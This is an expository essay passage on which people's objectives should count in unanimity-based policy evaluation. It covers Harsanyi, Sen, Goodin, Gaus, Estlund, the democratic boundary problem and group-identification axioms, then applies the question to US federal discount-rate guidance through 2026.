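Harsanyi thought that people's own preferences are the final test of what is good for them, but he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). Our moral commitments to other people rest on goodwill and sympathy, he argues, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else. A malicious person still belongs to the moral community, in his view, but has no claim to have their hostile preferences counted.

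This works for someone who hurts others for fun, but less well for Bob, the fanatic in Cederborg's example, who wants an AI to punish heretics because he thinks they deserve it. Bob would deny that he is malicious. To classify his objective, someone has to decide whether heretics deserve punishment, which is what he and the heretics dispute. Envy raises the same difficulty, since an envious neighbour and a principled egalitarian may have identical utility functions. Harsanyi acknowledges the problem in a footnote. He regrets that the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, gave no clear criterion for telling them apart, and he leaves the problem for another occasion. De Vita's *Individual preferences and social justice* concludes that a theory of welfare needs a moral foundation that does not depend on preferences.

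### Mistaken preferences

People also exclude preferences that rest on errors. Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, imagines that Ron has pneumonia and asks for medicine B, although only medicine A would cure him. Harsanyi would count Ron's *informed* preference, the one he would have if he knew all the relevant facts and made full use of them. He also sets aside "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands or a taste someone has talked themselves into because it is fashionable.

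When the facts are settled, requiring preferences to be informed does not assume the disputed conclusion. Suppose the fourth person objects to A because an old map shows the water reaching their farm, and a new survey shows that it won't. If they now value A at 0.5, every lottery between A and B is a gain for them, and the original passing range of 0.2 to 0.75 returns without anyone overruling their values. But if people also dispute the survey, whoever certifies the facts decides whose preferences count as informed. The requirement also doesn't exclude malicious preferences, since a sadist can be well informed.

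Information also does not supply missing objectives. Sen and Williams point out that someone living under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or the experience to know what it would be like. A policy that made the regime permanent might then pass the test.

### Preferences about other people's lives

Sen showed in 1970 that unanimity can conflict with personal freedom when preferences are meddlesome. In his example there is one copy of a scandalous novel. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it to his lewd neighbour. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. So both would rather the prude read it than the neighbour. But if each person may decide about his own reading, the neighbour reading it is better than nobody reading it, which is better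 than the prude reading it, so the three judgements form a cycle.

The cycle disappears if only each man's wishes about his own reading count. Both then prefer the neighbour reading the book to the prude reading it, so the unanimous preference reverses. This rule excludes what Ronald Dworkin called *external preferences*, which are wishes about what other people should have or do. Ng argues that social evaluation should ignore even kindly concern for others, because including it counts some people's welfare twice.

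Excluding people's concern for others is meant to stop them from interfering with one another, but under the dominance test it can also block a sacrifice someone wants to make. Suppose a policy leaves a father 1 unit worse off and his daughter 3 units better off, and he values each unit of her gain at half a unit of his own. The policy passes if his concern for her counts, because he gains 0.5 overall, but fails if that concern is excluded, because he loses 1.

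It is also hard to say where a person's own life ends. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, separately treats personal preferences that are based on external ones. A householder who wants no immigrants in his street can describe this as a wish about his own surroundings. Goodin, in *Laundering preferences*, finds that two ways of marking off a private sphere both fail. If private actions are those that affect nobody else, there are none. John Stuart Mill defined them instead as actions that do not damage certain interests that people ought to treat as rights, but then somebody has to settle first what the rights are, and that may be what is in dispute.

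### Laundering from the inside

Goodin proposes looking within a person's own preferences for reasons to disregard one of them. He calls this laundering and contrasts it with rights. A right rules out certain policies however many people want them, while laundering excludes certain preferences from the count.

Rights are not enough under the dominance test, because they forbid some policies but still let a malicious person veto the others. Goodin prefers to filter wishes for a different reason. He argues that a government that counts a wish to humiliate people has already insulted them, even if it never acts on the wish.

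Some of Goodin's grounds for ignoring a preference need no judgement about whether a goal is worthwhile. Ignorance can lead people to choose things they do not want. People also have preferences about their preferences, so an addict who wishes not to crave a drug gives others a reason to ignore the craving. People may also agree to give up their meddlesome wishes if everyone else does the same. Goodin allows this agreement to be hypothetical, though, and he concedes that the majority will never need the forbearance of some minorities, so it gains nothing from such a bargain with them.

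Goodin's remaining arguments apply more widely but are weaker. He argues that humiliating someone is satisfying only if society recognises that person's dignity, so the sadist's own wish implies that public policy should respect it. But a sadist can consistently want a society that respects people in general and makes an exception for him. Goodin also borrows Harsanyi's argument that planners count preferences out of sympathy and so need not count wishes that conflict with sympathy. Someone who thinks the test is meant to obtain consent has no reason to accept this.

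Public discussion can launder some preferences without a planner. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because they gave more weight to the community's interests during the meeting. He admits that "principled malevolence" can survive such discussion, and that planners may eventually have to fall back on ideals. A person's own standards can justify ignoring some of their wishes, but when a fanatic's wishes are consistent with his standards, others must rely on a premise he rejects to exclude them.

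### Gaus's eligible set

Philosophers who work on *public justification* have developed this problem furthest, for moral rules and laws instead of policies. They hold that people may impose a rule on others only if everyone subject to it has sufficient reason to accept it. Gaus, in *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), builds a version that closely resembles the dominance test:

1. The people whose verdicts count are the *members of the public*, idealised versions of the people who would live under the rule. They keep their own values and need not accept a rule for the same reasons.
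2. The idealisation is moderate. Members reason as well as one could fairly expect of real people, so they correct plain mistakes but do not know everything.
3. Each member ranks the proposed rules on some matter, together with the option of having no rule. Gaus calls that option "blameless liberty", because people may then do as they like and nobody has the standing to blame them. A rule is *eligible* if every member ranks it above having no rule.
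4. If every member prefers one eligible rule to another, the worse one drops out.

In the running example, let the first three people be the members and let doing nothing stand for having no rule. Lotteries between A and B are eligible if the share of A is strictly between 0.2 and 0.75, and so are these lotteries diluted with some chance of doing nothing. The fourth step eliminates the diluted lotteries because all three people prefer the undiluted versions. The members still disagree about which remaining lottery is best.

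Gaus's earlier work left such choices to politics, and Ganghof's *Does public reason require super-majoritarian democracy?* discusses a legislative procedure that would select one member of the eligible set. According to the PPE Society's *Jerry Gaus*, he later decided that the political process alone was not enough. In the 2011 book he relies on social evolution, in which people gradually come to follow the same rule because each does better by coordinating. Suppose most people already follow the lottery with a 30 per cent share of A. Someone with u1 would prefer a 60 per cent share, but gains 0.5 by going along and nothing by holding out for a rule no one else follows. Everyone therefore has reason to endorse whichever eligible rule takes hold. Which one does depends on history, including who had power, although no member ends up with a rule they rank below having none.

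The second step is as hard to fix as the earlier filters. Correcting the fourth person's map is a modest idealisation. But if the idealised person no longer minds losing the farm, the objection has disappeared because someone else's values have replaced the objector's.

The third step depends on the default. In Cato Unbound's *Drawing the Baseline* (2011), Richard Arneson objects that comparing proposals with having no political order arbitrarily privileges anarchy, since many people think anarchy would be terrible. If even one member preferred anarchy to every alternative, no government would be legitimate. The default also affects less extreme disputes. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* describes the politics that Gaus thinks can be justified to everyone as quite narrow and close to classical liberalism, which limits government and protects individual liberty. A critic could reply that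 the members who want the least government have the most effective veto.

Lister (2011) adds that reasonable people will disagree about which laws are eligible. Members can therefore disagree about the result of a procedure meant to deal with their disagreements. Eligibility depends on how one measures coercion and on whether members judge laws singly or in packages. Lister argues that only quite specific assumptions about these matters allow the test to rule out laws promoting a particular view of the good life while still permitting redistribution.

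### Reasonable people, qualified people

Other philosophers narrow the group whose acceptance counts. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), requires that the basic principles behind political power be acceptable to all *reasonable* citizens. Reasonable citizens will cooperate on fair terms if others do, and they accept that careful thinkers will go on disagreeing about how to live. Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), addresses justification to the citizens of an ideal liberal society, who already accept freedom, equality and fair cooperation, so the views of actual illiberal people do not affect the result. David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), requires acceptability to all *qualified* points of view and leaves who qualifies to further argument.

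Rawls's and Quong's accounts give Bob no veto. But an anarchist might seem to meet both of Rawls's conditions and still think that every state threatens fair cooperation. If so, no coercive law would pass Rawls's test unless its defenders also classified this kind of anarchism as unreasonable. The more objections they exclude, the easier agreement becomes, but the fewer people have received a justification they can accept.

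In 2002 Steven Wall asked whether a principle defeats itself if it holds that political power is legitimate only when every qualified person can accept its justification. The usual reason for this requirement is that it is disrespectful to subject people to demands they have good reason to reject. But the requirement also affects people, since a judge who follows it will strike down laws that some of them want. A cooperative and thoughtful person may believe that the state should promote the best way of life even if some citizens disagree about what it is. If that person is qualified, then not every qualified person can accept the requirement, so it fails its own test.

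Billingham argues in *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification* that philosophers like Gaus, who let people accept a rule for different reasons, cannot exempt the requirement from its own test. One could reply that the requirement is a standard for judging uses of power and is not itself a use of power. But these philosophers want to avoid moral authoritarianism, and in his view exempting their own requirement would be an instance of it. If they do apply it to itself, he argues, few if any laws will turn out to be justified.

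Estlund accepts that the requirement applies to itself, and answers that accepting it is part of being qualified. Qualified people then form what he calls an *insular* group, whose members all agree that members' objections, and no one else's, can defeat a justification. This removes the contradiction but does not identify the right group, since a sect whose members recognise only one another's objections is also insular. Estlund therefore holds that the requirement must also be true. In his *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* he places it within a broadly Rawlsian approach to political justification.

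Estlund successfully defends his view against the charge of inconsistency, but he concedes much of Wall's objection. Someone who believes the state should promote the good life, however fair and cooperative, loses their veto because they disagree with a philosophical principle. Estlund may be right that the principle is true, but he has to defend it as he would any other moral claim. He can't cite the agreement of qualified people as evidence, because he has defined them as people who agree with it.

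### Voting on who may vote

The same regress appears in democracies. Suppose a region with 1 million voters wants independence from a country with 10 million. If 60 per cent of the region's voters and 20 per cent of the other 9 million are in favour, independence wins when only the region votes but gets 24 per cent when the whole country does. Voting on who should take part does not help, because that vote also needs an electorate. Frederick Whelan named this the *boundary problem* in 1983. Tännsjö's *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* quotes Whelan's claim that democracy cannot settle "the logically prior matter of the constitution of the group".

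Valentini's *Who Should Decide?* describes three main proposals for who should have a say in a decision. The first includes everyone affected by the decision, the second everyone subjected to it, and the third people who share a nationality, culture or society. For the independence vote, the first would include the whole country and perhaps its neighbours, while the third might include only the region.

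Goodin argued in 2007 that including everyone affected is the most defensible rule for deciding who gets a vote, but that it includes many more people than expected. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who votes. Avoiding this circularity requires including everyone whom any possible decision could affect. For a state that might tax, trade or go to war, this is nearly everyone in the world.

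In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius thinks the democratic tradition can solve the problem. He distinguishes democracy as a method of making decisions from democracy as an ideal. The method needs an electorate before it can start, but the ideal can be a standard for judging electorates even if no one has voted on it. Like Estlund's appeal to truth, this ends the regress but will leave people who reject the standard feeling excluded.

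### A group that defines itself

Sometimes a group has to settle its own membership. If the Sikhs are to be the legal guardians of certain temples, for example, someone must first determine who is a Sikh. Kasher and Rubinstein, in *On the Question "Who Is a J?"* (1997), analyse such cases with the tools that Arrow used for voting. Each person in a society names the people they regard as members of the group, possibly including themselves, and a rule turns these opinions into a list of members. Kasher and Rubinstein propose five conditions, or axioms:

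- *Consensus*: the rule includes anyone whom everybody names and excludes anyone whom nobody names.
- *Symmetry*: if two people's opinions mirror each other and everyone else treats them alike, the rule includes both or neither.
- *Monotonicity*: a member who gains a supporter stays in, and a non-member who loses one stays out.
- *Independence*: whether a person belongs depends only on people's opinions of that person and on which other people belong.
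- *The liberal principle*: if anyone names themselves, the group is not empty, and if anyone does not, the group does not include everybody.

Only one rule satisfies all five. It includes exactly those people who name themselves.

To see why, suppose a rule excludes Ann although she names herself. If everyone else stops naming her, she is still out by monotonicity. Call the members at this point M. Now suppose that Ann and the people in M each name only themselves, while the rest name nobody. The rest are out by consensus. Ann and the people in M are in the same position, so by symmetry they are all in or all out. The liberal principle rules out an empty group, so they are all in, including Ann. But people's opinions of her and the list of other members are the same as before, so independence requires that she be out. A similar argument shows that the rule cannot include someone who doesn't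 name themselves.

Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On the Axiomatic Characterization of "Who Is a J?"*, proved that symmetry, independence and the liberal principle are enough, because the other two conditions follow from them. Kasher and Rubinstein had given an example meant to violate only consensus. Sung and Dimitrov found that when three people name nobody, the rule in this example includes all three, which also violates the liberal principle.

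A great deal therefore rests on the liberal principle, which looks mild because it restricts only the extreme cases. Asa Kasher had earlier proposed a rule that violates it. His rule starts with the people whom everyone names, adds anyone whom those people name, and continues until there is nobody left to add. Suppose four people give these opinions:

| Person | Names as members |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 |
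| 2 | 1 and 3 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 and 4 |

Self-inclusion gives a group of persons 1 and 4. Kasher's rule starts with 1, adds 2 and then 3, and leaves out 4 because no member names 4. A majority vote admits only 1. Kasher and Rubinstein think fairness may require self-determination for a political group but not for a profession, because few people would accept someone as a surgeon just because they claimed to be one.

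Dov Samet and David Schmeidler's *consent rules*, which Cho and Saporiti generalise in *Group identification with (incomplete) preferences*, fall between self-inclusion and majority voting. Under these rules, a person's view of themselves decides whether they are included only if a set number of people support it. If people who name themselves need one other supporter, person 4 is excluded again.

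Miller, in *Separation of Decisions in Group Identification*, derives self-inclusion from a different requirement. Deciding who belongs to both of two groups, or to at least one of them, must give the same answer as deciding about each group separately and combining the results. Majority voting fails this requirement. If the first two of three voters think Ann is a Sikh and the last two think she is a resident, separate votes classify her as both, but a single vote on whether she is both goes against her because only one voter thinks so.

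Kasher and Rubinstein's other two results are closer to Arrow's. Suppose everyone agrees that the group includes some people but not all, and the rule has to respect this. If the rule also satisfies consensus, and a person's membership depends only on opinions of that person, then a dictator decides who belongs. Majority voting can violate the requirement that someone be left out, because three people might name {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}, which would put all three in the group. *A Proof for 'Who is a J' Impossibility Theorem* (Saporiti, 2011) derives the result from decisive coalitions, which had earlier been used to prove Arrow's theorem. The last result concerns sorting a society into any number of classes. If the rule puts two people together whenever everyone thinks they belong together, and judges each pair separately, then there is an oligarchy whose members must all agree for two people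 to share a class, and whose agreement is enough.

Kasher and Rubinstein describe their analysis as a purely logical exercise and do not endorse self-inclusion. Someone who dislikes the conclusion can look for an axiom to reject. They also take as given the list of people whose opinions count, so their model shows how a known society might define a group within itself, but not who belongs to that society.

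### Where the regress can stop

A decision-maker can settle the question with a substantive moral standard, as Estlund does and as Harsanyi does when he excludes malice. This can deny a veto to Bob, and to the fourth person if their motive is resentment, so many more policies pass. But people who reject the standard must live with policies that the decision-maker calls unanimous without counting their objections.

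An existing electorate, court or committee can also decide. This produces an answer, but a bare majority vote on membership can undo the protection the test is supposed to provide. Suppose the four people in the example vote on whose objectives count, and expect to settle afterwards on the Nash bargaining lottery. The first three gain from dropping u4 and outvote its owner. The first person then proposes dropping u2 as well, so that A can pass. A is worth 4 to that person and the lottery only 1.375, while the third person gets 1 either way and will agree in return for a small favour. A then passes the dominance test even though the second person loses 1, so the test now allows whatever a majority supports. A constitution can prevent this by protecting some members from exclusion, but someone had to choose earlier whom to protect. Sen and Williams question whether a society needs a single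 supreme body to decide what is right. If several bodies share power, each may use a different admissible set.

Self-inclusion admits anyone who can come forward. It leaves out infants, animals and people not yet born unless someone speaks for them, which raises the question of who may do so. It also yields fewer verdicts, because once the fourth person comes forward, no lottery between A and B passes, whatever the motive for the objection.

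Including everyone's objectives avoids having to choose among them, but Pareto dominance then ranks hardly any policies. If the set contains every conceivable objective, it contains −u for each function u, and any policy that gains under one loses under the other, so no policy dominates doing nothing. Limiting the set to the objectives of people now alive is already a choice about whom to exclude, and Bob and Dave may still be enough to block every policy.

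## Discount rates: a dispute over the admissible set in practice

Economists have long disagreed about which objectives are admissible among those that differ only in their discount rate. The United States government publishes the rates its agencies should use to assess regulations, and has changed them twice since 2023.

### Why each rate is an objective

If money earns 3 per cent a year after inflation, 100 today grows to about 156 in 15 years, so a gain of 156 in 15 years is worth 100 today. The *present value* of a plan that brings x₀ now, x₁ in a year, x₂ in two years and so on is

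PV = Σ xₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ,

where r is the discount rate. The higher the rate, the less the distant future counts. In September 2026 the Congressional Budget Office put the long-run shortfall in Social Security, the American public pension scheme, at 4.55 per cent of taxable payroll, down from about 4.7 per cent a year earlier. According to the Cato Institute's *Why the Congressional Budget Office's Social Security Shortfall Looks Smaller* (2026), much of the drop comes from higher forecast interest rates, which shrink the present value of future shortfalls without closing them.

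In that case the rate is a forecast. When a government decides how much to do for people who will live in 50 years, the rate also involves ethics. The Ramsey Rule, named after Frank Ramsey, shows how:

r = ρ + η · g

Here g is the growth of consumption per person, a matter of fact, though hard to predict. The term η measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. The term ρ, the rate of *pure time preference*, is a discount on people's well-being simply because it comes later.

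The best-known dispute followed Nicholas Stern's review of climate change for the British government. In the working paper of *On Multiple Discount Rates*, Chambers and Echenique quote Hal Varian's summary of it. Stern wanted 0.1 per cent, William Nordhaus preferred 3 per cent, and Varian called the choice "inherently an ethical judgment". If we take both numbers as values of ρ, and assume growth of 1.3 per cent and η = 1, the discount rates are 1.4 and 4.3 per cent. Paying 100 now for a gain of 400 in 50 years has a net present value of 100 at Stern's rate and −51 at Nordhaus's.

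Each rate therefore acts as an objective, under which the value of a policy is its expected present value.

### Three projects

Take three projects and the rates of 2, 3 and 7 per cent, all of which have had official standing in Washington. A pump costs 100 now and brings 400 in 15 years. A sea wall costs 100 now and brings 400 in 50 years. A cheap landfill saves 100 now and costs 400 to clean up in 50 years. At the three rates, 400 is worth 297, 257 or 145 today if it comes in 15 years, and 149, 91 or 14 if it comes in 50. The net present values are:

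| | 2 per cent | 3 per cent | 7 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | 197 | 157 | 45 |
| Sea wall | 49 | −9 | −86 |
| Landfill | −49 | 9 | 86 |

The pump passes the dominance test, and would do so at any discount rate up to 9.7 per cent. The sea wall produces a gain only at rates below 2.8 per cent, and the landfill only at rates above that, so both fail. Any lottery between the two also fails, because one project's gains exactly equal the other's losses.

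Suppose the government could borrow for 50 years at 2 per cent after inflation, the rate that Vought (2026), in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, forecasts for 30-year Treasury bonds this year. It could borrow the 100, build the wall, repay 269 out of the 400 in year 50 and keep 131. Nobody would pay anything before then, so the combined plan would be a gain at every discount rate. But the government can't repay bonds with cleaner air or longer lives unless it taxes the people who enjoy them, and heavy borrowing may crowd out private investment that would have earned more than 2 per cent.

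### Which rates to check

An agency that admits every rate from 2 to 7 per cent has infinitely many objectives, but for many projects it needs only one calculation. If all the costs come before all the benefits, the agency can value both as of a year in between. A higher rate then makes the costs larger, because they have had time to accumulate interest, and the benefits smaller, because they are still to come. Net benefit therefore falls as the rate rises, so a project that passes at the highest rate also passes at every lower one. If all the benefits come before all the costs, passing at the lowest rate is enough.

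Checking only the two ends of a range of discount rates can mislead when gains and losses alternate. A gravel pit might bring 100 now, cost 500 to turn into a reservoir in 25 years, and bring 580 in 50 years. Its net present value is 11 at 2 per cent and 28 at 7 per cent, but −6.5 at 3 per cent. The value is negative at every rate between about 2.4 and 4.7 per cent.

The reason is that the 3 per cent objective is not a weighted average of the other two. Matching the value it places on money in year 25 would take a weight of 69 per cent on the 2 per cent rate, but matching the value it places on money in year 50 would take 58 per cent. For a project with only two dates, such as the sea wall, a single set of weights always works, so the middle rate is redundant. The same problem can arise in choosing between two projects whose costs come first, since the difference between their cash flows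 may change sign more than once.

Chambers and Echenique also study agreement across every discount factor δ = 1/(1 + r) from 0, where the future counts for nothing, to 1, where it counts as much as the present. Hardly any public project passes this test. The pump fails because at δ = 0 only its cost counts, and the landfill fails because at δ = 1 the clean-up outweighs the saving. Gaining 1 now and losing 1 next year passes. So does gaining 1 now, losing 2 next year and gaining 1 the year after, since its present value is (1 − δ)², which is never negative. In *The Pareto Comparisons of a Group of Exponential Discounters* (Chambers and Echenique, 2020), they work out what everyone agrees on when the discount factors fill a given interval.

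Risk makes agreement even harder. Suppose the pump has an even chance of bringing 800 or nothing. Its expected present values are unchanged, but a very cautious person may refuse it at every discount rate because it has a 50% chance of losing 100. *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy* (2026) extends unanimity over discount rates to such cases by requiring one project to beat another at every combination of discount rate and risk sensitivity.

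### Unanimity, weighted sum and worst case

The working paper sets out three ways of ranking streams when the admissible discount factors form a set D:

- *Unanimity*: x is at least as good as y if Σ δᵗxₜ ≥ Σ δᵗyₜ for every δ in D.
- *Weighted sum*: give each δ a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and rank streams by the weighted average of their present values.
- *Worst case*: rank streams by the smallest value of (1 − δ) Σ δᵗxₜ over D. The factor 1 − δ ensures that a constant stream has the same value at every rate.

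The unanimity rule is equivalent to weak dominance and selects only the pump. With equal weights on 2, 3 and 7 per cent, the weighted sums are 133 for the pump, 16 for the landfill and −16 for the sea wall. If 2 per cent gets half the weight and the other two rates get a quarter each, the sea wall rises to 0.5 and the landfill falls to −0.5. Under the worst-case rule, only the pump beats doing nothing.

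Chambers and Echenique prove that, under a continuity condition and a condition excluding trivial rankings, a weighted sum is the only complete ranking that respects agreement across all discount factors and satisfies a version of independence. The result is close to Harsanyi's, and like his it leaves the weights open. In 2001 Martin Weitzman had proposed averaging as a way to represent economists' disagreement. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) points out that his solution implies that people become less impatient about more distant trade-offs. With equal weights, the single rate that would give the same present value is 4.0 per cent for money one year away, 3.2 per cent for 50 years and 2.5 per cent for 200, because the value of distant money soon becomes negligible under the high-rate objectives, so the comparison depends mostly on the low-rate ones.

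A planner who averages may therefore make plans and then abandon them. With equal weights, the planner rejects building the sea wall now but favours a plan to build it in 50 years for a benefit in 100 years, because that plan is worth 4.4 today. After 50 years, a planner still using equal weights will value the wall at −16 and cancel it. Sticking to the plan would require raising the weight on 2 per cent to 59 per cent by then, much as a machine serving several parties shifts weight towards those who predict well. A planner who requires unanimity avoids this problem, since postponing a project doesn't change the sign of its value at any of the discount rates.

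The choice made by the worst-case rule depends on the units and on the default. Suppose the 400 is flood damage that the wall would prevent. Without the wall, the loss of 400 in year 50 has a present value of −149, −91 or −14, depending on the discount rate. With the wall, the loss is 100 now at every rate. The worst case is −149 without the wall and −100 with it, so a cautious planner builds. But if we multiply the present values by 1 − δ, as Chambers and Echenique do, the worst cases become −2.9 without the wall and −6.5 with it, and the planner does nothing. Multiplying by this factor does not change which option is better at any single rate.

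Chambers and Echenique (2018) present the weighted-sum and worst-case rules alongside a *multi-utilitarian* rule, which scores a stream by its worst result across several weightings. If the two weightings used above are the only admissible ones, the wall scores −16 and the landfill −0.5, so the planner still builds only the pump. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) proposes another compromise, a cautious rule that lets the planner take some rates more seriously than others. If such a planner also respects experts' unanimous preferences, only the rates that the experts recommend can count, so the planner must still decide which experts to ask.

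### What experts recommend

Weitzman surveyed more than 2,000 economists. The mean rate they gave was 3.96 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.94. A sample of 50 especially distinguished economists disagreed about as much, with a mean of 4.09 and a standard deviation of 3.07.

In *Discounting Disentangled* (2018), Drupp, Freeman and colleagues asked over 200 experts about the risk-free discount rate for long-term public projects and its components. The median recommendation was 2 per cent. The 2015 version of the paper reports a mean of 2.27 per cent and a range from 0 to 10 per cent. The experts agreed more on which rates were acceptable than on which rate to recommend. Over three-quarters found 2 per cent acceptable, and over 90 per cent accepted some rate between 1 and 3 per cent.

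How much agreement this shows depends on which rates the admissible set includes. If it includes every recommended rate, one respondent out of 200 can make even the pump fail, because at 10 per cent its benefit of 400 is worth only 96. If the set runs from 1 to 3 per cent, the pump passes easily, but the sea wall is still unranked because it is worth 143 at 1 per cent and −9 at 3 per cent. The wall passes if the set contains only the median rate, but that gives up the requirement of unanimity, since up to a quarter of the experts did not find that rate acceptable.

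Drupp and colleagues also found that most experts did not follow the simple Ramsey Rule when they recommended a rate. Many wanted official guidance to take more account of uncertainty, changes in relative prices and other ethical approaches. Two experts who recommend the same rate may therefore have based it on different considerations.

Even two experts who follow the rule can agree for different reasons, and Mongin would want to know what those reasons are. With growth of 2 per cent, an expert with ρ = 0 and η = 1 recommends a discount rate of 2 per cent, and so does one with ρ = 1 per cent and η = 0.5. Both approve the sea wall. If the growth forecast rises to 3 per cent, their rates become 3 and 2.5 per cent, and only the second expert still approves.

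The same group, Nesje, Freeman and colleagues, later surveyed philosophers as well as economists. They argue that a more inclusive and deliberative approach to justice between generations can lead to support for climate action across disciplines. This makes it plausible that people with different values can back similar climate policies, but it is weaker evidence that they would agree on any particular project. People who support similar overall paths for emissions can still disagree about whether to build a sea wall that breaks even at a discount rate of 2.8 per cent.

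### The official American rates

Circular A-4 is the Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on regulatory analysis. The version of 17 September 2003 directed agencies to use discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent, as the American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* notes. The 3 per cent rate represented how people trade off consumption now against consumption later, and the 7 per cent rate represented the return on private investment. The landfill produces a gain at both rates, while the wall produces a loss.

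The government published a draft revision in April 2023 with a default rate of 1.7 per cent and raised the rate to 2.0 per cent in the final version of 9 November. OMB (2023) announced the change in the Federal Register four days later. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), the new version applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules from 1 January 2025.

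On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). Section 6(b) required the director of OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 version. The director did so on 12 February 2025 in memorandum M-25-15, according to OMB's list of memoranda. The list has no later memorandum on Circular A-4 up to 24 June 2026, and the 2003 version appears to be still in force in October 2026.

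| Admissible rates | Pump | Sea wall | Landfill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7 per cent (2003) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| 2 per cent (2023) | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| 3 and 7 per cent (reinstated in 2025) | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| All three rates | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The verdicts on the wall and the landfill reversed in 2023 and again in 2025. Either version of the official rates gives a clear verdict on both projects, but someone who takes all three rates seriously cannot reach a verdict on either. The 2023 revision replaced the whole set of objectives, whereas adding or removing one objective could have changed the verdicts in only one direction.

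The wall passed only because OMB both lowered the 3 per cent rate to 2 and dropped the 7 per cent rate. With rates of 2 and 7 per cent, it would have been a gain at the first and a loss at the second, and with 3 per cent alone it would still have failed. Bergeson and Hutton report that OMB used almost the same method as in 2003 with newer figures, so lowering the rate was partly a factual correction. Removing 7 per cent was a decision about which kind of return should count. The Competitive Enterprise Institute objected in *Comments to the Office of Management and Budget* that any choice of rate is an ethical one, and that basing it on the return on government bonds was as arbitrary in 2003 as in 2023. This objection applies equally to the reinstated 3 per cent rate.

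The 2003 set may also have been wider for the longest projects. Chambers and Echenique report that OMB recommended rates between 1 and 7 per cent for costs and benefits that fall on different generations. At 1 per cent the wall is worth 143, so an agency that included this rate would have found no agreement on the wall or the landfill.

The 2023 version also let agencies use distributional weights, which count a dollar for more if it goes to a poorer person. Xie notes in a later article on the draft and final versions that this recommendation survived the consultation. Such weights can reverse the result at either discount rate. At 3 per cent, the wall breaks even if a dollar to the people it protects counts for 1.10 times as much as a dollar to those who pay. At 2 per cent, it fails if a dollar to the people it protects counts for less than 0.67 times as much, as it might if people in 50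 years are much richer. But the growth term in the Ramsey Rule already allows for people becoming richer, so an analyst who used both could count that growth twice. Kenkel, an economist who commented on the draft, considers whether to add up dollars or weight them by their effect on welfare to be an old dispute that will outlast both versions.

The discount rate matters particularly in the current deregulation programme. Executive Order 14192 requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for each new one, and the office that keeps the accounts uses a rate of 7 per cent. Its example in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* converts a continuing cost of $200 million that starts in 2025 to $187 million in 2024 terms. The office argues that the rate doesn't bias the comparison between the costs of one action and the savings from another, since either may come first. This is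 reasonable if only costs and savings count. But repealing a rule that requires sea walls, like the landfill, would save 100 now and lose 400 50 years from now, and a rate of 7 per cent strongly favours repeal once those lost benefits are included.

OMB uses other rates for other purposes. Circular A-94 covers federal programmes more generally. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) replaced the circular's 2023 version with the 1992 version. The 2 per cent bond rate in the borrowing example comes from an appendix to that circular. Vought's memorandum of March 2026 restricts the appendix to lease-purchase and cost-effectiveness analyses and excludes regulatory analysis, so the rate at which the wall would be approved is not an official rate for analysing flood regulation.

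Agencies can also change a verdict while keeping the same discount rate. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would stop putting a money value on the health benefits of some air pollution rules while it looked for better methods. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that the agency will still estimate the reduction in emissions, and that the Clean Air Act requires it to set standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. The official calculation therefore doesn't always decide the policy. But if the pump's 400 were a health benefit and an agency left it out, the calculation would show a loss of 100 at 2, 3 and 7 per cent.
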